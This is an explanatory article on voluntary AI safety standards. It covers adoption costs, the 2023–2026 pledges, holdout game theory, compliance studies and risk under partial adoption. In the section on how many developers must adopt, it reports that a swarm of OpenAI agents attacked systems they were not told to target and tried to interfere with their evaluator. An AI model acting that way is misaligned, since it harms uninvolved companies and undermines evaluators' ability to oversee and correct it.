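# Holdouts and the need for broad adoption in voluntary AI safety standards

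## Voluntary safety standards among AI developers

A voluntary safety standard for artificial intelligence is a set of safety practices that a company may legally refuse. The standards with the most at stake concern frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, several governments have asked these companies to sign safety standards, and the companies have also written their own. A signatory is a developer that publicly accepts a standard, an adopter is one that does what the standard requires, and a holdout is one that stays outside a standard others want it to join. A signatory may never become an adopter. Because nobody can compel a holdout to join, the benefit of a voluntary standard depends on which developers adopt it, and that depends largely on what they would have to give up.

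### What adopters do and what it costs

Most frontier standards draw on the same few practices. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compares the policies of the twelve developers that had published one by December 2025. Most of these policies focus on severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or mount a serious cyberattack.

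Much of the work is testing for dangerous capabilities. Staff and outside specialists try to establish whether a model could, for example, help a person with little training produce a pathogen. For its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, Anthropic ran uplift trials, in which novices attempt a task with the model's help so that testers can measure how much it helps. Anthropic also tested the model on tasks involved in acquiring a pathogen and on a public set of biology questions. Such tests can easily underestimate a model's abilities if testers prompt it badly, and seven of the twelve policies include a promise to draw out its full ability. The developer pays for specialists and computing time, and testing also delays the sale of a finished model, which is probably the greater burden.

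Eleven of the twelve policies cover the protection of a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Under the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), companies agreed to give access only to staff whose jobs require it and to run a programme against insider threats. These measures cost money and get in the way of a company's own researchers, but a developer would want some of them even without a commitment, because the weights are some of its most valuable property.

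In an outside evaluation, people who do not work for the developer check its claims. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside those companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the results. Outside evaluation takes staff time and exposes the developer, because outsiders see things it would rather keep from competitors and may publish an unwelcome finding.

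The most demanding promise is to set in advance a level of capability or risk beyond which the developer will not release a model, or will not continue developing it, until adequate safeguards exist. Nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. A developer that keeps this promise forgoes revenue from the model and may permanently lose customers if a rival releases a comparable one in the meantime.

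In February 2025 the forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, described the same costs as advantages for a developer that ignores safety while others observe it. Such a developer moves faster, spends less and may capture market share or a technological lead. A testing team costs about the same whatever competitors do, but withholding a model costs fairly little if every rival holds back too and possibly a great deal if none does. METR's counts only partly fit the expectation that developers will promise the less expensive measures and omit the more expensive ones. Eleven policies cover weight security and eight cover halting development, but full-strength testing, hardly the most expensive measure, appears in the fewest.

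### Four forms of standard

Developers take on these practices in four forms, which differ mainly in who can change the terms.

The simplest voluntary standard is a company's own policy. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and METR's *Published company policies* lists its successors up to version 3.4, four of them dated between February and May 2026. A company that writes its own standard can improve or loosen it within weeks, without anyone's permission.

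In a joint pledge, several companies agree to the same text, usually with a government as host. No company can change the text alone, and each can see who else has signed. Any company can still abandon the pledge, and Wildeford points out that doing so carries little immediate penalty unless governments and the public are paying attention.

A code linked to a law is closer to being mandatory. Developers can refuse to sign the code but must still comply with the law, and signing gives them a recognised way to show that they do. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI works this way.

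Technical standards come from standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members agree on the wording by consensus. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) include both specifications for a technology, such as a uniform test of reliability, and management standards, which set out how an organisation should handle its risks. They argue that these voluntary standards are a more practical option for AI than traditional regulation, because people close to the technology write them and can revise them quickly. Uptake so far gives that argument little support. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study centred on bias in language models, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed fifty experts on AI standards, who said that few companies adopt the international ones. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on AI management, was an exception. Adoption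 is low partly because industry groups and government institutes publish guidance on the same topics. The finding about adoption rests on the experts' impressions, since no public dataset records who has adopted which standard.

Wildeford describes voluntary standards as steps toward law. A company tries a practice, companies and governments turn it into a shared pledge, the pledge becomes an industry norm, and legislators make it law if too few companies follow it. American aviation rules developed in roughly this way, though Wildeford notes that aviation had decades for this and AI may not.

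### The pledges of 2023 to 2026

President Biden's administration obtained the first joint pledge on 21 July 2023. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the seven signatories. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Under the eight commitments in the July 2023 text, companies would let internal and external teams attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, share information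 about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and build systems for problems such as cancer and climate change. None of the commitments required a company to hold back a model. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so a signatory that trained no such model gave up very little. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

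On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a stronger pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including xAI, Mistral AI of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later, by METR's count. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. If safeguards could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets each company choose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so a company could keep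 the pledge with either a strict threshold or a lax one. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said regulation would have to accompany it.

The EU Code followed in 2025. Its signatories sort their models' systemic risks into measurable tiers. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

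### Two games that developers might be playing

A developer's decision to adopt a standard depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do, and game theory has simple models for such choices. In one model, two developers, A and B, each choose once whether to adopt a standard, without seeing the other's choice. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium when neither developer could do better by changing only its own choice. Such a pair tends to last because neither developer has a reason to change its choice, but the outcome need not be good for anybody.

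Suppose that a developer loses 3 units in money, time and market position by adopting the standard. Suppose also that each adoption gives both developers a benefit of 2, because an industry with fewer accidents keeps the public's trust. If both adopt, each gains 4 and loses 3, for a net gain of 1. If only one adopts, it gains 2 and loses 3, for a net loss of 1, while the other gains 2 and loses nothing. These numbers are invented, and only the ranking of the results affects the structure of the game. A's result is listed first in each cell.

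| | B adopts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A refuses | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B adopts, A gets 1 by adopting and 2 by refusing. If B refuses, A loses 1 by adopting and nothing by refusing. A therefore does better by refusing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both refuse and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had adopted. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by testifying against the other, whatever the other does. Its only Nash equilibrium is for both to refuse.

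In a variant of this example, adoption still costs 3 and joint adoption still brings each developer 4, but a single adopter achieves nothing. That might be true when the standard requires withholding a dangerous kind of model, because one developer's restraint protects no one if the other releases it.

| | B adopts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| A refuses | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

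A now does better by adopting if B adopts and by refusing if B refuses, since a lone adopter loses 3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but one who waits for the stag while his partner chases a hare goes hungry. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both developers adopt and one where both refuse. Each developer prefers the first, but a cautious one may still refuse. If A thinks B will adopt with probability *p*, A's expected result from adopting is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−3), or 4*p* − 3, which beats refusing only when *p* is above 0.75.

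In the stag hunt, A needs confidence that B will adopt. Inspections or an arrangement for both to adopt on the same day might provide it without threats. In the prisoner's dilemma, that confidence does not help, because when B adopts, A earns 2 by refusing and 1 by adopting. The payoffs have to change, and either a penalty of more than 1 unit for refusing or a reward of the same size for adopting is enough.

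A penalty of 1.5 units for refusing would solve the prisoner's dilemma but only partly solve the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, mutual refusal would remain an equilibrium because a lone adopter would still lose 3 units and a refuser only 1.5. The penalty would still help, because A would need to think B only 37.5 per cent likely to adopt before adopting itself.

A good deal therefore depends on the market gain a developer gets from refusing while its rival adopts. If this gain is added to the stag hunt and is below 1 unit, A still prefers to adopt when its rival does. If the gain is above 1 unit, A prefers to refuse when its rival adopts, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

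Wildeford thinks AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company can gain a lot by holding out while others adopt a standard. Roberts and Ziosi give this view some indirect support. They observe that companies agree on compatibility standards with little prompting, since products that work together reach more customers, while standards against harm usually need some push from regulators, buyers or reputation. But low uptake would also fit a stag hunt, in which each company prefers to adopt if the others do, because mutual refusal is an equilibrium in both games. Companies signed commitments in batches in 2023 and 2024, which looks a little more like a stag hunt, but signing takes little effort and is weak evidence that a company would accept the burden of adopting.

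Developers may also differ in their payoffs. If developer A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, it will refuse to adopt the standard, and developer B will expect this and refuse too, even if it has the payoffs of the stag hunt. The most useful thing to know about any frontier developer is whether it would join its rivals or take advantage of their restraint if it were sure they had adopted.

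## Free riders, strategic holdouts and signatories who do not comply

Developers stay out of a standard for several reasons, so a measure that persuades one developer to adopt it may have no effect on another. Non-participants fall into five kinds, which differ mainly in what would persuade them.

### Five kinds of non-participant

A free rider benefits from the safety measures other companies pay for without paying for its own. It wants its rivals to follow the standard because their care protects the whole industry's reputation. Observers can recognise a free rider when the organisers remove a clause it complained about and it then objects to another. Better drafting will not persuade such a company to join. It will join only if a reward or penalty is larger than what it saves by refusing.

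A strategic holdout expects to join eventually but delays or refuses to get better terms. It usually asks for a specific concession, often one that benefits only itself, such as a later deadline or an exemption for its type of model, and signs soon after getting it. Granting the concession encourages other developers to wait as well. The organisers do better if the agreement can go ahead without the holdout, and if they promise from the start that latecomers will get no better terms than anyone else.

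Other developers object to the standard's content. They may believe that a required test measures nothing useful, or that secrecy about model weights slows down safety research. A sincere objector wants the clause removed for everyone, including its rivals, and has often made the same complaint long before being asked to sign. It may already follow the parts of the standard it agrees with. The organisers can change the clause if the objection is sound, or let the developer sign the rest. The EU Code permits partial signature, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

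A developer may fully support a standard but be unable to afford the specialists or computing time needed to comply. Its financial accounts are some evidence of this, as is a pattern of adopting the cheap measures, omitting the expensive ones and accepting help when offered. Shared testing facilities, a subsidy or duties that grow with a company's size would enable it to comply. Few frontier developers should need to make this claim, since a company that can pay to train a model near the frontier can usually pay to test it, but smaller companies that sign the same pledges may not be able to.

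A signatory that does not comply is harder to spot, because it publicly accepts the standard but leaves some or all of it undone. It may have signed only for the good publicity, or it may have intended to comply and let the work slip when a release was due. The signs are missed deadlines, unpublished reports, or claims of compliance without proof. The remedy is to make commitments precise enough to check, have someone outside the company check them, and attach consequences to breaking them.

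### How the last owner can take most of the surplus

The textbook case of a strategic holdout comes from buying land. Suppose a builder needs ten adjoining plots for a factory. Each plot is worth $100,000 to its owner, and the ten together are worth $1.5 million to the builder, so the project creates a surplus of $500,000. The builder buys nine plots at $100,000 each. Without the tenth, it can only resell them for the $900,000 it paid, so completing the site is worth up to $600,000 to the builder. If the last owner holds out for $590,000, the builder still gains $10,000 by agreeing. The owner then takes $490,000 of the surplus, and the nine neighbours who sold earlier get none of it.

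The tenth plot is no better than the others, and its owner can charge more only because they sell last. Every owner can see this, so each would rather wait, and the builder may never get its first plot. Fairly modest demands can also stop the project. If all ten owners insist on $60,000 above their own valuation, they are asking for $600,000 from a surplus of $500,000. The builder's best protection is an alternative plot. If an eleventh would serve as well as the tenth, the two owners have to compete, and the price falls back towards $100,000.

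Bondholders face a related problem when a company cannot pay its debts. Suppose a company has issued 100 bonds, each promising $1 million. In bankruptcy the holders would recover $400,000 per bond. The company would be worth $65 million if it survived, so it offers to exchange each old bond for a new one worth $600,000. If all the holders accept, they all do better than in bankruptcy. But a holder who refuses while the other 99 accept still has a claim to the full $1 million, which the company can pay because the others agreed to take less. Up to twelve holders with one bond each can refuse and still be paid in full. If thirteen refuse, the company owes $65.2 million, which is more than it would be worth, and the exchange fails.

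The small bondholder is closer to a free rider, because the exchange succeeds without it. An investor who owns thirteen bonds is a strategic holdout. It can block the exchange alone, so it can demand up to $12.8 million for its bonds when the offer was $7.8 million. Many bond contracts deal with both problems by letting a large majority of holders accept terms that bind the rest. A voluntary safety standard cannot do that, since any developer may refuse it. A frontier developer whose refusal would make the standard fail is in the same position as the tenth landowner, except that it gets weaker terms instead of more money.

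In a hold-up problem, which is easily confused with a holdout problem, one party exploits an investment that its partner has already made. Suppose a testing firm spends $5 million on equipment that works only with one developer's models, expecting a fee of $8 million. Once the equipment exists, the developer offers only $3 million. The firm has no other customer for it, so it accepts and loses $2 million. A firm that foresees this will not build the equipment. A binding contract signed before the firm spends anything would solve the problem, but it would not help against a strategic holdout, whose power comes from refusing to sign.

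The two can occur in the same deal. If the builder could resell its nine plots for only $700,000, it would pay up to $800,000 for the tenth. Of that, $600,000 reflects what the plot adds to the site, and $200,000 is the loss on earlier purchases that the builder would avoid. Developers that adopt a standard early could face something similar. If their spending pays off only when a particular latecomer joins, that latecomer can ask for a lot in return.

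### Signing as hidden refusal

Non-compliance can do more harm than an open refusal. In the stag hunt above, a developer whose rival refuses openly can refuse too and lose nothing. If the rival signs but secretly ignores the promise, the developer adopts alone and loses 3 units.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a signatory that secretly cheats gains the same 1 unit as a company that openly refuses to sign, and it keeps the good publicity of signing until it is caught. If outsiders would catch a cheat one time in four, the penalty must be above 4 units to outweigh the 1-unit gain. The 2023 White House commitments had no penalty, and no one was assigned to monitor them.

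Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure how far the sixteen signatories had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

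| Company | Signed | Indicators met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73.3% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 66.7% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53.3% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50.0% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50.0% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 46.7% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43.3% |
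| Scale AI | September 2023 | 40.0% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 36.7% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13.3% |

The average was 53.3 per cent. The paper's text gives both Palantir and Scale AI 36.7 per cent, but the figures above come from its scores for each indicator, and only these reproduce the averages it reports.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and most signatories met none. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, because it scores Palantir zero in the text but gives it full marks in the tables. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. All sixteen companies reported what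 their models could do, which also helps the companies sell them.

Not every missing point is a broken promise. A zero means the researchers found no public proof, and the companies had promised to publish proof only under the commitment on public reporting. Companies also have good reason to keep their defences against theft private. Some commitments hardly fitted the companies that made them. For example, companies that mostly do not build models promised to protect model weights.

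Other scores are probably too generous. Companies without audio or image models passed the watermarking indicators automatically, which helps to explain the average score of 92.2 per cent on those indicators. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

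The companies described their own compliance more favorably. Salesforce took credit for rewarding people who report flaws but had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems. Meta counted the public release of information about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments. Such claims are hard to refute because the commitments never defined what would be enough to fulfill them. Wang and colleagues want future pledges to state what evidence would show success, to fit each signatory's business and to require regular public reports. They single out a web page on which Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken.

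The closest measurement from 2026 is the Future of Life Institute index, in which seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers judged safety practice in general, so the grades cannot show whether compliance with the White House commitments has risen or fallen since 2024.

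The scores suggest that a signature guarantees very little. Mistral has signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, but it came last with 0.33 on a scale that runs to 4.3. DeepSeek, which has signed neither, scored 0.47. Z.ai, which signed at Seoul, scored 0.88, and Alibaba, which did not, scored 0.87.

### Late and missing frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments allow a clearer test of compliance because they set a deadline for a safety framework. There was already some reason to doubt that developers would comply, because four major developers had agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, and Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

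The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined the original sixteen signatories three days earlier (MLex, 2025). On 19 February, The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks such promises, announced that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept theirs.

Some of these companies were merely late. An early version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's list of published frameworks, includes only a draft from xAI and nothing from Nvidia. Both had published by December 2025, bringing METR's count to twelve of the twenty signatories. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices, and six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation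 Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Mistral and Zhipu still had no framework in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Publishing a framework does not prove compliance. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the twelve published documents and finds many promises too vague for anyone to tell whether the company kept them. A company that adopted all its peers' best practices would score 54 per cent, three times the current median. A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

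### Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum

The six highest scorers in the White House study were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety founded in 2023. They averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. Forum members earned most of the credit on one indicator, belonging to a group that shares information about risks, but this accounts for only 3.3 points of the gap of almost 34. The members are also large companies, and all of them signed in the first round. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that suited the commitments.

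The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the Forum's news listing as of September 2026, the most recent new members were Amazon and Meta, who joined in May 2024. Judging by its announcements, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are not members.

Some developers outside the Frontier Model Forum may not qualify for membership. A member must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, and the Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A member must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to society, publish guidelines for managing those risks, have a review process that can delay a release, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. Mistral has no published framework, so it would probably fail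 the safety criteria. xAI has a framework and models near the frontier, so its absence looks more like a choice, made either by xAI or by the Forum's members.

Free riders miss some of the benefits of membership. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. A free rider does not automatically get this information, although it can read the technical reports that the Forum publishes.

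Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a separate standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would not be members at launch unless the founders bring them in.

### Why motives are hard to infer

A developer that refuses a standard has reason to present itself as a principled objector, whatever its real motive. A free rider that admitted its motive would invite a penalty. A strategic holdout that admitted it would sign in return for a small exemption would get only that, whereas claiming principle makes its refusal look final and may draw a better offer. A developer that refuses because it is short of money does not want its investors to know. A signatory caught ignoring a rule can also claim principle, by saying that the rule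 was misguided and that its own methods are safer.

If every kind of holdout gives the same explanation for not signing, the explanation does not help an observer tell them apart. Suppose one holdout in four objects on principle, but all of them claim to. An observer who hears one of them say so should still put the chance that the claim is sincere at one in four.

A company's conduct is better evidence of its motives, but often not enough to identify them. Meta declined to sign the EU Code, yet it has published a Seoul framework and, according to the Future of Life Institute, put most of it into practice. Meta may accept safety work but object to this particular text, or it may want softer terms from the EU, or hope to avoid the burden of the Code while others bear it. Mistral's missing framework is just as ambiguous. The institute's reviewers observed that Mistral's leaders regularly play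 down frontier risk, which suggests that they disagree with the content of the Seoul commitments. But the company did sign them, so it may have wanted the publicity or found the work too expensive.

Organisers can test a developer's stated reason for refusing by offering to remove it. If they propose to drop the disputed clause for every signatory, a sincere objector should sign, and a free rider will find another reason to refuse. An offer of free testing works the same way for a developer that says it cannot afford to comply. A strategic holdout is harder to identify, since it may also accept the change. But given a choice, it would prefer an exemption for itself alone, which leaves its rivals bound by the clause, while an objector who thinks the clause harmful should want it removed for everyone. Organisers have to honour any offer that a developer accepts, and a clever holdout may recognise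 the test and answer accordingly, so these tests are worth running only for a developer whose absence would seriously damage the standard.

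## How many developers must adopt before a standard works

A common objection to voluntary standards is that they achieve little unless nearly every capable developer adopts them. Anthropic accepted a version of this objection when it rewrote its own policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the measures it expects to take regardless of others from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. The company reasons that society faces the combined risk from all developers, so if a careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, those others would set the pace of development and the world might become less safe.

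Anthropic stood to gain from this conclusion because it released the company from its most expensive promise, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes has not yet arisen. It also had a reason to change its policy that was unrelated to its rivals. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the old policy required very costly measures at high capability thresholds, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one.

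The objection rests on three premises. The first is that one careless developer can cause the harm alone. The second is that developers outside the standard already have the dangerous capability or soon will. The third is that cautious adopters lose users, staff or the technological lead to these outsiders. An outsider here is any capable developer that does not follow the standard, whether it refused to join, signed but did not comply, or was never invited.

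Events in 2026 support the idea that one developer is enough to cause harm. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems they had not been told to target, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks more powerful agents could, within six to twelve months, build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI was hardly a holdout, though, since it had the highest score of any company in the study of the White House commitments. The attack is therefore also evidence that some risk would remain even if every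 developer took part.

There is less evidence that caution drives users to developers outside the standard. The newsletter Technically reports that Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, have gone from a negligible share to a majority of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. But the users who switched are mostly ordinary customers, and price probably explains much of the change, since the Chinese models are often far cheaper. Nobody seems to have measured where malicious users go after a model refuses their requests.

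Researchers have moved much less, at least between countries. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025. She says leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and she doubts that a slowdown would drive away enough people to matter. Her figures do not cover moves from one American company to a less cautious one, which are much easier.

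### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Even if all three premises hold, the damage an outsider does depends on how the developers' efforts combine. Economists usually assumed that contributions to a public good add up, as donations to a lighthouse fund do. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. With a weakest-link good, everybody gets the level that the smallest contributor provides. If households on a low island each build a stretch of sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and the public needs only the best one.

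The protection that society gets from five developers' safety efforts is the sum of those efforts if safety is an additive good, the minimum if it is a weakest-link good, and the maximum if it is a best-shot good. If four developers make an effort of 9 and the fifth makes an effort of 1, the sum is 37, the minimum is 1 and the maximum is 9.

| Type of good | Efforts of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 | The fifth developer goes from 1 to 5 | One careful developer goes from 9 to 10 |
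|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 37 | 41 | 38 |
| Weakest-link | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Best-shot | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The objection to partial adoption is correct for weakest-link goods. In that case, the four careful developers get nothing for their extra effort, and each member of the group has what Hirshleifer calls a "veto". The objection is mostly wrong for additive goods and entirely wrong for best-shot goods.

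One advantage of weakest-link goods is that a participant cannot free ride, because cutting its effort to the lowest in the group also cuts the protection it receives. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. This is somewhat encouraging for the organisers of a standard, but players in the experiments took turns, so later players could see what earlier ones had done. Developers often cannot see what other developers have done, and a developer can still benefit from free riding if it wins enough customers from more careful rivals.

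Few real goods are as extreme as these. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, studies the cases in between, including "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contributions matter most but the others still count. Most AI safeguards probably fall between the extremes, and a safeguard's position can change as outsiders become more capable.

### Four adopters and an outsider

An invented example shows how much the type of good matters. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe by losing control of a model, and adopting a standard cuts a developer's chance to 0.2 per cent. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus the product of the developers' chances of avoiding one. If no developer adopts the standard, this chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. If four adopt it, the chance is 1 − 0.998⁴ × 0.98, or 2.8 per cent.

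| Adopters | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 64% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 56% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 48% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 37% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 25% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 10% |

Each adopter lowers the yearly risk by 1.7 to 1.8 percentage points, whether it joins first or last. Four adopters therefore provide almost four-fifths of the benefit of five. The objection is right that one careless developer can still cause a catastrophe, but that alone does not make partial adoption worthless.

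The last developer is important in another way. With four adopters, the outsider accounts for about 70 per cent of the remaining risk, and a one-in-four chance of catastrophe over a decade is hardly a success. Someone who judges a standard by how much it reduces risk will be fairly content with four adopters, but anyone who finds a risk above, say, 10 per cent a decade intolerable needs the fifth to adopt too.

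Suppose that the whole risk comes from malicious users, who are spread evenly across the five developers. An adopter's model refuses nine in ten of their requests, which is why its risk falls from 2 per cent to 0.2. If the refused users gave up, the table above would still be right. But suppose nine in ten of them go to the one developer that has not adopted. The four adopters have turned away 7.2 points of risk between them, and about 6.5 of those points move to the fifth developer, whose own risk rises from 2 to 8.5 per cent. The total is then 9.2 per cent, compared with 9.6 before anyone adopted, so the four companies' spending on the safeguard has achieved almost nothing. If the fifth developer also adopts and the refused users have nowhere to go, the total falls to 1.0 per cent, so nearly all the benefit comes from the last adopter, as with a weakest-link good.

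This result depends on the outsider's model being as useful to an attacker as the others. The table below shows what happens when it is weaker and nine-tenths of refused users still switch to it.

| Chance that an attack using the outsider's model succeeds, compared with the other models | Total risk with no adopters | Total risk with four adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Half | 8.7% | 5.0% |
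| A quarter | 8.2% | 2.9% |

With a much weaker outsider, partial adoption works almost as well as it did when users did not switch. But this holds only if the outsider's model is too weak for the particular attack. A model can be well behind the frontier and still write convincing fraud emails, so attackers who want those lose nothing by switching to it. The outsider's model also improves, so an outsider in the bottom row today may be in the top row a year later, when the same attack has become easy for both its model and the adopters' models.

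### Who counts as everyone

Which developers count as "every capable developer" depends on the danger. For an attack that only the newest models can carry out, the group might be two or three American companies. For an attack that last year's models could carry out, it includes several Chinese developers and anyone who has downloaded their models. A standard that covers every capable developer today will stop doing so when trailing developers reach the capability level needed for the attack, unless they have adopted it by then.

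Most of this argument is about Chinese developers and open-weight models, which overlap a good deal. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains that most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also lists open-weight models from OpenAI and Google, and Alibaba offers some of its models only as a hosted service.

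The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated how far open models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing.

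Later estimates make that less clear. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on a combined measure of hacking ability. On general ability, Epoch AI had found a gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's best models are six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. In late November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the lag might grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented American chips and find it harder to train their models on the outputs of American ones. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on public and private tests, suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

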